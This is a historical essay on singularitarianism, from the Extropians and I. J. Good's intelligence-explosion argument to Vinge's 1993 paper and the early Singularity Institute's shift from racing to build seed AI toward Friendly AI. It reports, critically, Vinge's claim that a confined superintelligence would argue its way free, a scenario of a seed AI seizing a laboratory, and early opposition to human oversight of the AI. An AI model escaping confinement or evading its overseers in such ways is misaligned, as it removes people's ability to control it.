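# Singularitarianism and the early Singularity Institute

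## Transhumanism, the Singularity and the word "singularitarian"

Singularitarianism is a movement within transhumanism. Its members expect technology to produce minds smarter than human ones, probably within decades, and believe people should act now to shape that event. They call the creation of such minds, and the change that follows, the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), turned the idea into a programme of action in 1999 and 2000 and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to carry it out. Some of the movement's ideas came from the transhumanists of the 1990s, and others from a speculation, then more than thirty years old, about machines that design machines.

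### The Extropian circle

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), the biologist Julian Huxley was apparently the first to use the word, in 1957, for the belief that the human species as a whole could transcend itself. Its modern sense comes from Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California and changed his name from Max O'Connor. In a lexicon of the movement's terms, More (2001) repeated his 1990 definition of transhumanism as any philosophy of life that seeks to use science and technology to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form.

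More's own version was Extropianism, the libertarian-leaning branch of transhumanism. He and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), version 3.0 of the movement's creed, listed seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thought its email list mattered more, and many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He remembered the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson and Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko as some of its more thoughtful regulars, though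 he said the quality of the posts varied a good deal.

These transhumanists liked to coin words. More's lexicon defines "deathism" as the acceptance of death and "disasterbation" as idly fantasizing about catastrophe without considering how likely it is or how people might prevent it.

The Extropians disagreed among themselves about how libertarian they were. Bostrom saw a clear libertarian flavour in the early movement. More (1997), in a message to the Extropians list, granted that most of them might call themselves libertarians but denied that the principles required it. He said an Extropian could favour taxes to pay for school vouchers, or government action against global warming. Bostrom had asked him whether someone could be an Extropian while believing that only a world dictatorship could prevent a nanotechnological disaster that would end life on Earth. More replied that such a person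 might support the dictatorship for a time, if survival came first, but that no Extropian could advocate it under anything like normal assumptions. The Singularitarians inherited this distrust of coercion, along with the problem of what to do if a technology really is that dangerous.

### Good's argument

The case for expecting a Singularity goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. According to a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and take control, and Good described a mechanism in 1959. Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then probably build the equal of a human baby at many times the expense, and the equal of the baby Newton for a little more.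 People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science at that stage.

The version that everyone quotes is from 1965, and it runs as follows.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
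3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Bostrom's history, like many other retellings, ends its quotation just before the proviso about docility. The omission is unfortunate because much of the later dispute about superintelligence (a mind far beyond the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task) is about that clause. The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, and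 that it would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". The century ended without such a machine, but his prediction about neural circuitry has held up better.

There is a gap between steps 3 and 4, because a machine that designs better than people do might not be able to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled this gap in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first such machine, then designing it is within human ability. The machine is a better designer than any human, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same argument applies to each later machine, so the sequence continues.

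But whether it continues far enough depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regarded this as the crucial assumption and named several ways it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, an endless series of such gains compounds to only about 21 per cent. In Good's defence, the thesis has to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and only over the steps from slightly above human level to far above it. Whether it does is an empirical question that Good's reasoning cannot settle.

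The argument also doesn't establish how long any of this takes. That requires a separate argument about speed, which Chalmers traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to an article Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. Physical limits would stop the doubling at some point. Either an intelligence explosion or a speed explosion could happen without the other.

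### Vinge's paper of 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, gave the event its name. He recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*'s entry for "singularity" is his short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. In it, he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics and the ability to predict both break down.

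A decade later, Vinge (1993) made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks might wake up together with their users, the links between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He expected one of these to succeed "within thirty years", and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes depend.

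Vinge acknowledged that the basis for his dates was uncertain. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, so that the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the last group was right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a Singularity, only very powerful hardware that never wakes up.

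Vinge thought that people would be unable to predict what followed. He called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers, whose trade is extrapolation, had met it first, as "an opaque wall across the future". He reasoned that animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an "essential singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity.

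Vinge objected that Good's machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would eventually come up with some "helpful advice" that sets it free. Built-in rules would also fail, because strict ones would make the machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. For the same reason, he thought no law could prevent the Singularity. He considered human extinction one possible outcome. People could still set the initial conditions, and Vinge recommended more work on joining people to computers, which he thought an easier route than pure AI. He had hoped this route would also prove clearly safer, but admitted by the end of the paper that it had not.

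Vinge made quite definite guesses about what would come after the Singularity, including minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. These guesses are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can be known about that future, and fit better with the milder claim that familiar ways of forecasting stop working.

### Three schools

By the 2000s "Singularity" had come to mean several things. More's lexicon combined two ideas, defining it as a moment when development accelerates enormously, so that nobody can reliably conceive of what comes after. In an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), then called the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

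| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
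| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology; once technology improves intelligence, the loop closes | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, since accelerating technology brings smarter minds closer, smarter minds accelerate technology, and the result is likely to be strange. The strong claims conflict. Someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. That means forecasting what minds beyond human understanding will do, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. It also means assuming that progress will keep the pace it had under human engineers. Under the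 strong explosion claim it cannot, because the engineers would by then think at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky described these two conflicts but did not spell out the third, which is between the strong event-horizon and explosion claims. If the future beyond the horizon is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict a surge to the limits of physics.

The "more than one" in the explosion claim comes from nuclear physics. If each improvement triggers half of another on average, a single improvement leads to two in total and the process dies out. At nine tenths, the total is ten. Above one, the total has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the process stops it. The strong claim therefore depends on whether this number is above one, and in 2007 nobody had measured it. How fast such a surge would be is a separate question, which later models of "takeoff" address.

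Yudkowsky illustrated the event horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level. But someone who cannot foresee a single move can still predict with confidence that Deep Blue would beat them. The example therefore supports the core claim but counts against the word "absolutely".

The scheme works better for classifying claims than for classifying people. It lists Vinge under the event horizon, but in his 1993 paper he also used a hardware trend to estimate when the Singularity would happen and described a runaway like Good's. He did not contradict himself, because he extended the trend only up to the Singularity.

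### The word "singularitarian"

Mark Plus, an Extropian who also coined other words for the movement, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. He did little with it. Yudkowsky was looking for a way to promote the Singularity apart from the Extropians. In a reply on the Extropians list, the pseudonymous Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quotes him as advising against the word "Extropian" unless necessary, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". According to Yudkowsky's later account, reproduced in an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he asked Plus for "ownership of the word" when he decided to build his own movement, and Plus granted it.

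Yudkowsky used his ownership of the word to change what the ending "-arian" meant, from a believer to an active advocate. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable "and who works to that end". (The text is dated 1 January 2000, but the surviving version is a revision of 19 April 2001 and mentions ideas he developed in between.) He named transhumanism and Extropianism as the movement's intellectual heritage. The definition included people who wanted only a particular kind of Singularity, which mattered once he began to doubt that every kind would be good.

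The name was still unsettled in September 2000, when members of the Singularitarians' mailing list asked for a vote between "Singularitarians" and "Singularians". When someone on the Extropians list proposed "Eliezerarians" instead, Yudkowsky answered "This is not a cult!" and said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil adopted the word in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book about accelerating technology with a chapter entitled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". For Kurzweil, a singularitarian is anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, whether or not they work towards it. Others use the term even more loosely for everyone who predicts a Singularity, which is roughly what Plus originally meant. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".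 Any argument about the movement depends on which definition is used, since someone who expects superintelligence and dreads it is a singularitarian in the loosest sense but the opposite of what Yudkowsky meant by the word.

### The institute in outline

Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, in July 2000, and by September he was signing his emails as its research fellow. The institute first aimed to bring about superintelligence quickly, but within a year it had begun to turn its attention to making such a mind safe for people. It later ran the Singularity Summit, a conference for a wider public. Chalmers wrote his analysis of Good's argument after being invited to speak at the 2009 summit. That year Singularity University, a separate organisation, opened in Silicon Valley to teach future leaders about accelerating technology.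 *The Singularity Wars*, an essay on the confusion between the two bodies, recounts that the university eventually bought both the summit and the "Singularity" brand. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence.

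## The first singularitarian position: build superintelligence as soon as possible

Between 1999 and 2001, Yudkowsky argued that people should create a smarter-than-human mind as fast as they could, because he thought this gave humanity its best chance of survival. He was nineteen when he began to gather supporters for this aim, and he wrote most of the movement's founding texts.

### A mailing list for people who would act

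Yudkowsky started with a mailing list. In April 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky 1999) invited readers of the Extropians list to apply for a new one, which would open on 11 April. (His page for the list gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th", and later chronologies repeat it, but 11 March was a Thursday that year.) He admired the Extropians as very intelligent people who threw off "sparkles of concentrated future shock", but he kept hearing three complaints about their list: it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody talking had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor.

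So Yudkowsky vetted the members. He wanted the list to be tolerable to an AI researcher, a science-fiction author or an Internet tycoon with only a slight interest in the Singularity. Because the movement had plenty of smart people but little money, he would relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who might be curious. Most posts were meant to announce projects, businesses and things people could lend each other, such as web space. The list largely excluded philosophy and ethics, including the question of whether a future is desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to argue about those could go back to the Extropians. This suited people who had already made up their minds, but it left little room to discuss whether a superintelligence would be good for people, a question on which Yudkowsky would soon change his mind.

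The list did lead to some action. According to a notice on the news site of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, Aaron Davidson and David Gobel formed the distributed-computing company Vastmind after discussions on that site and the Extropians list. In June 1999 Yudkowsky distinguished the two groups by saying that a futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals.

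### The nine principles

In an early draft of *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle a strict test that would apply even to a Singularitarian AI. He had to qualify most of them until they stopped being interesting. Four remained as definitions. The other five describe what most Singularitarians think, and someone can reject any of them and still be a Singularitarian. The remarks on Friendly AI (a self-improving AI designed so that its goals stay good for people) are later additions.

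The principle called "Singularity" concerns what a member expects to happen. Yudkowsky thought these expectations shaped people's personalities but should make little difference to what they did. In his view, someone who expects only an economic boom that ends poverty should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expects every human to live in a private paradise inside a planet-sized computer. That works as long as all the expectations are good, but his examples here don't include anyone who thinks a superintelligence might well kill everyone, and such a person would divide their efforts quite differently.

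Activism is the duty to act as well as believe. Yudkowsky graded it at 25 per cent for helping when an opportunity turns up, 50 per cent for looking for opportunities, and 80 per cent for planning and creating them. He admitted that many members had little to do yet except wait.

Under the principle of Ultratechnology, the Singularity has to be a natural event that people bring about by technical means. Yudkowsky wrote that "if you do something by pressing a button, it's technology", whereas chanting a spell is magic. The principle excludes people who want to bring about Armageddon rather than the Singularity itself, and he suggested that they call themselves Armageddonists. It also rules out the idea that a new personal philosophy could make someone smarter than human, since the improvement has to be in the hardware. Members may believe that the Singularity is the Apocalypse of their religion,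 or that humanity is destined to reach it for moral reasons, as long as they keep quiet about it and don't let it affect the engineering. Yudkowsky wanted a strict boundary between technology and magic because he expected "a lot of loonies" once the movement went public.

Globalism excludes anyone who wants a private Singularity. A woman might try to cause a Singularity because she believes that the first human to upload her mind to a computer will rule the universe and leave everyone else behind, and she wants to be first. Yudkowsky called such a person a posthumanist, not a Singularitarian. He compared her to a man who is no libertarian because he wants liberty only for himself and could as easily support a dictatorship. Globalism doesn't require altruism or the majority's consent, but a Singularitarian must share the majority's fate. He may be seeking godhood, if he believes that it is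 open to everyone. He may think that the first group to build AI will control everything, if he would let another Singularitarian get there first. He may even believe that the Singularity will exterminate humanity, if he expects to die too.

Apotheosis, one of the descriptive principles, is the hope that every human being will grow endlessly in mind and character, without dying. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be unattainable, because superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for "spare atoms".

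In the principle of Intelligence, Yudkowsky explained why he deferred to a greater mind. A Neanderthal could not have followed a modern argument about morality, and Yudkowsky thought he would himself get everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He inferred that equally deep arguments remained undiscovered, and he called this his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian. The inference is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that a smarter mind could find such arguments, not that it would act on them or care about people at all.

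Under the principle of independence, each Singularitarian treats the Singularity as a personal goal. If every other Singularitarian died in a "tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on. If Alice gives Bob a million dollars and Bob hires Carol to write an AI, none of them owes the others gratitude or obedience, because each is using the others to pursue their own goal. Yudkowsky suspected that this principle reflected his own philosophy more than the community's.

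He made most of his case for haste under the two remaining headings: Solidarity, the idea that the Singularity belongs to all of humanity, and Nonsuppression, the rule against trying to stop technologies one fears.

### The case for haste

The simplest argument is that if a superintelligence would end ageing and disease, more people die each day it is delayed. Yudkowsky's figure was 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year. His four grandparents were still alive, and he did not want them to die.

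The death toll has not fallen since, so that premise still holds, but whether it favours haste depends on the risk. The world had about six billion people in 2000, and a little under 1 per cent of them would die during a year's delay. If the builders could use that year to lower the chance of a superintelligence killing everyone by more than one percentage point, waiting would save more of the people then alive than would die during the delay, even without counting later generations. The argument is therefore strong only for someone who thinks that the danger from AI is tiny or that extra time would not reduce it. In 1999 Yudkowsky seems to have been such a person. He had invented the term "seed AI" for a machine that improves itself, and when another list member worried about the dangers, he replied that he certainly wasn't worrying about a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis.

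Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, to lead quickly to a war that could wipe out the human race. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence", he wrote in the Principles. He wanted the superintelligence first because it could at least have a conscience.

The dates behind this race come from *The Plan to Singularity*, in which Yudkowsky (2000) estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by about 2010, and expected AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He thought a determined effort could make up AI's lag of about ten years behind nanotechnology, but not uploading's lag of thirty. He admitted that he found it hard to picture the stages by which nanotechnology would lead to war. He expected one mainly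 because nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limits that discourage the use of nuclear weapons. With so little time, he concluded, "I don't think we can afford to be picky" about the kind of Singularity.

He also described a method for such choices, which he called navigation. List the possible futures, estimate how likely each becomes under a given action, multiply each probability by the value of that future, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the Singularity with 50 per cent. The alternative lowers these to 20 and 45 per cent. He did not work the example out, but if all other futures count as zero, the riskier action wins only when the Singularity is worth more than twice what the war would cost:

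0.50*S* − 0.30*W* > 0.45*S* − 0.20*W*, which gives *S* > 2*W*.

Here *S* is the value of the Singularity and *W* is the loss from a war. Yudkowsky said he never did the sums because estimates within a factor of ten were enough. But he gave the Singularity a single value, as though it could have only one outcome. If it could either go well or kill everyone, the calculation also has to include how haste changes the odds of each.

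The predicted nanotechnological war did not come by 2010 and has not come since, and nobody has built the self-copying assemblers it would need. One can still argue more generally that a superintelligence, if built soon enough, might prevent some other catastrophe. But only a specific danger expected fairly soon would justify a rush, and the failed forecast left the movement without one.

Yudkowsky was very afraid of nanotechnology but opposed banning it. He argued that a ban in the Western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. For everyone who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably someone with the opposite view, and if the two camps sabotaged each other, both would lose. Fear also spreads, so a law on nanotechnology would soon extend to AI. And nobody understands the future well enough to choose which technologies to suppress. Nanotechnology, for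 example, might prove necessary for the hardware that AI runs on.

No government has banned AI research, so the prediction that a ban would leave it in worse hands is untested. The prediction is most convincing as an argument against a ban that only some countries adopt. Yudkowsky favoured stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, though not their invention, so he accepted that some control of a dangerous technology was possible. MIRI has since drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, the sort of measure he then expected to backfire. His appeal to human ignorance also counts against his own programme, because someone who cannot trust himself to decide which technologies to stop has as much reason to distrust his decision to launch one on behalf of the whole planet.

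Yudkowsky also argued that if humanity survived another thousand years, someone would build an AI or rewire a brain whatever safeguards were in place, so delay would not change "the fundamental options facing the human species". It still seems plausible that someone would eventually do it, but it doesn't follow that delay changes nothing. The options change if the designers learn something in the meantime about how to make such a mind safe, and the institute's later work rested on that possibility. Yudkowsky also noted that if intelligent species usually either destroy themselves or create superintelligence, some of the superintelligences should have reached Earth by now, but there is no sign of them. He could think of no outcome that explained this, and still recommended going as fast as possible.

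Yudkowsky also considered what people should want if they somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, Singularitarians included. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity" and thought it might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He did say that it was much less attractive than Apotheosis. Evidence can't refute this preference, but the comparison with old age overlooks the fact that old age kills individuals and leaves their children alive. The preference also fits poorly with the argument about deaths, because a superintelligence that exterminates everyone saves none of the 150,000.

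### The Plan to Singularity

The idea for the Plan came to Yudkowsky before dawn on 28 April 1999, when he saw a route from a new programming language to a self-improving AI. He announced the Plan to the Extropians on 1 January 2000 in Yudkowsky (2000), *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010. In the document itself, he wrote that 2005 would be better. He thought AI had to arrive by then to come before nanotechnology, though he was not predicting that it would.

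The goal was a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human, understands its own source code and rewrites it. The improved program rewrites itself again, and this repeats until it reaches the limits of its hardware or is intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected the program to pass quickly through the human level. Evolution had produced human intelligence by a different process, so he saw no reason for a self-modifying mind to stop improving at the same level.

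He had set out the design in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he first announced, half finished, in Yudkowsky (1998), *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*. One of its alternative titles was "Applied Theology 101". It divided a mind into "domdules", or domain modules, that each handle one kind of subject matter. He drew on David Marr's model of human vision, in which the brain gets from flat pixels to solid objects through an ordered series of intermediate features. He thought an AI needed something similar for programs, which he called "2.5D code".

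A domdule does four things. One for a company's cash flow, for example, *represents* the accounts as data, *notices* simple facts such as a sudden drop, *understands* how those facts bear on a goal, and *invents* a plan that meets the goal. Aicore was to be the shared architecture for these modules, so that an AI that had learned to look for anomalies in one domain could soon do so in another. The most important module would deal with source code. Humans have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", as Yudkowsky put it, so a programmer is like a blind painter who has to place each pixel separately. His model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that learned its own rules of thumb and had done well at game-playing and chip design. He regarded it as the only attempt so far to build an actual mind.

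Flare, the programming language, would represent programs, their data and their state while running in XML, a standard format for labelled, nested information. Any part of a program could then carry notes about its purpose, which an AI could read and add to. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of design notes but no finished design, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware".

The stages fit together as follows.

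1. Volunteers build a basic version of Flare, while a small team builds the first Aicore, with modules that people write by hand.
2. Later versions put Aicore inside the language, and AIs around the world share what they learn through a common pool.
3. The AI learns to translate any program into Flare and back into fast machine code. Since it can now read and improve any program, it can improve its own.
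4. The modules learn to connect themselves without human help.
5. A research project turns the best Aicore into Elisson, the seed AI proper.

Yudkowsky thought a true mind was too complex for any one project to write. He therefore wanted Aicore to be open source, so that anyone could use and change the code, as with the Linux operating system. He expected an industry to grow up around it because AI would make software cheaper to write and debug, and by his figures information technology already accounted for half of American capital spending. Writing and debugging software did become one of the main commercial uses of AI, as he predicted, but the systems that do it are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and code rather than programs assembled from hand-written domdules.

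He allowed four years to win a substantial number of users, and conceded that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". He allowed six more years for the rest. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space and a crude seed AI that could run on the enormously powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible.

A non-profit institute would pay for the core work. Yudkowsky guessed that it could start with about $100,000, and that finishing before nanotechnology arrived would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. He expected venture capitalists to want secrecy and profits, so he looked to rich individuals instead, and hoped to make the Singularity "the charity of choice for every technomillionaire" in Silicon Valley. The investor Peter Thiel did become a major donor within a few years.

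But Yudkowsky did not want the institute's donors to control the AI. His nightmare was a board that liked the idea of the Singularity but lost its nerve when the machine was ready, or insisted on rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Asked who should decide how to program the last AI, he answered "Well, me, of course", then said more seriously that it should be whoever understood it best. The engineers would have the right to leave with the code and start a new institute. He also opposed a vote, whether among Singularitarians or the whole planet, because once the design became a political question, governments and television commentators would have a claim to decide it too. If a government restricted AI research, the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground with anonymous programmers.

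His rule for publicity was that introductory articles could leave out the more shocking parts, but writers must not say anything they did not believe, and readers who later learned the rest should not feel deceived. The Singularity itself was to arrive quietly. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, gave the timetable he hoped for on 8 January 2008. At 9 a.m. the seed AI begins to rewrite itself wholesale. At 10 it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, at 11 its assemblers are spreading through the atmosphere, and at 2 p.m. the Singularity happens everywhere, with "No time to panic". The tone is playful, but the Plan contains much the same sequence, with days or weeks allowed for the nanotechnology. This sequence is hard to reconcile with Solidarity, because the Singularity was supposed to belong to humanity, yet most people would learn of it only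 afterwards if all went well.

### What the institute dropped

Yudkowsky's co-founders at the Singularity Institute were Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. MIRI describes the institute's first aim as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed chronology by outsiders, instead quotes the purpose on the institute's tax forms, "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two accounts are compatible if the word "Friendly" was added later. This is likely, because American charities file these forms after the year they cover, and Yudkowsky was developing the idea of Friendly AI in the months after the founding.

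He still intended the institute to build a superintelligence. When it gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, the institute said in its announcement, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by developing and teaching the first seed AI to surpass humans. Other Singularitarians also began to emphasize safety as well as speed. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated list of questions and answers that already mentions Friendly AI, Worley wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". He thought there was a high chance, for the moment, that it would go wrong, but he saw no reason to delay because he expected the same research to bring it closer and make it safer. He reported that most Singularitarians agreed that if the Singularity had not happened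 by 2030, some disaster had probably prevented it.

The Plan lasted eight months. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had added a note that much of it was obsolete. The institute would not develop its AI as open source and might not need an AI industry at all. Instead, a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He said he now understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources than he had thought, but he kept the old strategy as a fallback. His confidence came from the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he had released in May with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky 2000, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*). In January he had argued that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. The institute never built a seed AI, so its experience does not support his later view, and his January estimate of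 the difficulty seems more accurate.

Flare lasted a while longer than the rest of the Plan. The institute formally launched the project in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, and Yudkowsky forwarded the news to the mailing lists in *Fwd: flare announcement* (2001). He told the news site KurzweilAI that current programming tools were inadequate for AI and that Flare would let an AI inspect and modify its own source code (*XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched*, 2001). The foreword to the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) was titled "Earth needs Flare". The language was based on XML, an unusual choice because programs written in it are long and full of angle brackets. Yudkowsky answered that Flare needed XML's underlying tree structure, in which every node can carry notes, and that programmers would normally write in a more readable form.

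Yudkowsky called the first version of Flare the easiest and most conventional project in the whole Plan. In the Plan, he hoped to release that version within a year of handing the project over. The Singularity Institute wrote on Flare's website that it hoped to see the first line of code in late August 2001. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003 because of technical difficulties and a change of priorities, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

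## The second position: a superintelligence must be designed to be friendly

The programme of 2000 relied on the assumption that a superintelligence would know better than people what is right, and would act on it. Yudkowsky abandoned this assumption over the next three years. He came to think that a self-improving machine would pursue whatever goals its design happened to give it, and that nearly all such goals would be fatal to people. The institute would therefore have to find goals that were not fatal and build a machine that pursued them.

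### The argument Yudkowsky abandoned

His early trust in superintelligence rested on an argument from 1997. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of essays on his own mistakes, reconstructed it roughly like this:

1. Either life has a meaning, and some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none, and every outcome is worth zero.
2. If every outcome is worth zero, no choice matters, and that case drops out of any calculation of expected value. So people should act as though life has a meaning.
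3. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to agree on what the meaning is. The problem is probably too hard for humans, who need a superintelligence to solve it.
4. A superintelligence that works out what is right will do it.
5. So building one is the right thing to do, if anything is.

Under this argument, the risk that the machine might exterminate humanity was not a valid objection to building it. Either extermination was right, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case building the machine wasn't wrong either.

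The cancellation in step 2 is sound as arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let *B* and *N* be the values of building and not building if it does. The two choices are then worth *pB* + (1 − *p*) × 0 and *pN* + (1 − *p*) × 0, so the second terms make no difference. As Yudkowsky later noticed, they would also make no difference if the value were 100 instead of 0. His mistake was in what he counted as a meaning, because he assumed that an action is right only if some argument for it would persuade any possible mind. There may well be no such arguments, but it doesn't follow that all outcomes are equally good for the people who live through them. For example, someone can want to stay alive even if they couldn't prove to an arbitrary machine that it should let them.

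Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he came to this objection in 2000 while thinking about Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. It occurred to him that some people, presumably including Atkins, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. They would then have a reason to back a rival project that respected their wishes, and Yudkowsky could not bear the idea of a fight over the Singularity. He also felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not come to regret it. So he began to work out a fallback morality in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic, thinking of it as a small fix to an otherwise perfect theory.

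Yudkowsky became fully convinced later, while writing science fiction. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled that in 2001 he still saw Friendly AI as something to do just to be sure, because he didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. Then he tried to write a story about a device that forces a chosen outcome to happen, without thinking or evolving. Until then he had treated natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. The device gave him a third example, and he saw that all three were what he called optimization processes, which squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible. Such a process needs no wisdom about which region to choose. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing and filled its part of the universe with generic tools, "computers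 without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

### When the institute changed its mind

MIRI dates the change to 2000–2003, and the documents support this, though many accounts say 2005. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he was twenty, and Atkins was already funding the institute, before he admitted that there was a problem. The institute dates from 27 July 2000, and Yudkowsky turned twenty-one on 11 September that year. If he remembered both details correctly, his first doubt came at about the time of the founding. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, reproduces an early description of the institute's plans. The description already includes "Will transhumans be friendly to humanity?" among the questions that the institute's AI design should help to answer. It cites *Coding a Transhuman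 AI* for details, so it probably predates the first text on Friendly AI.

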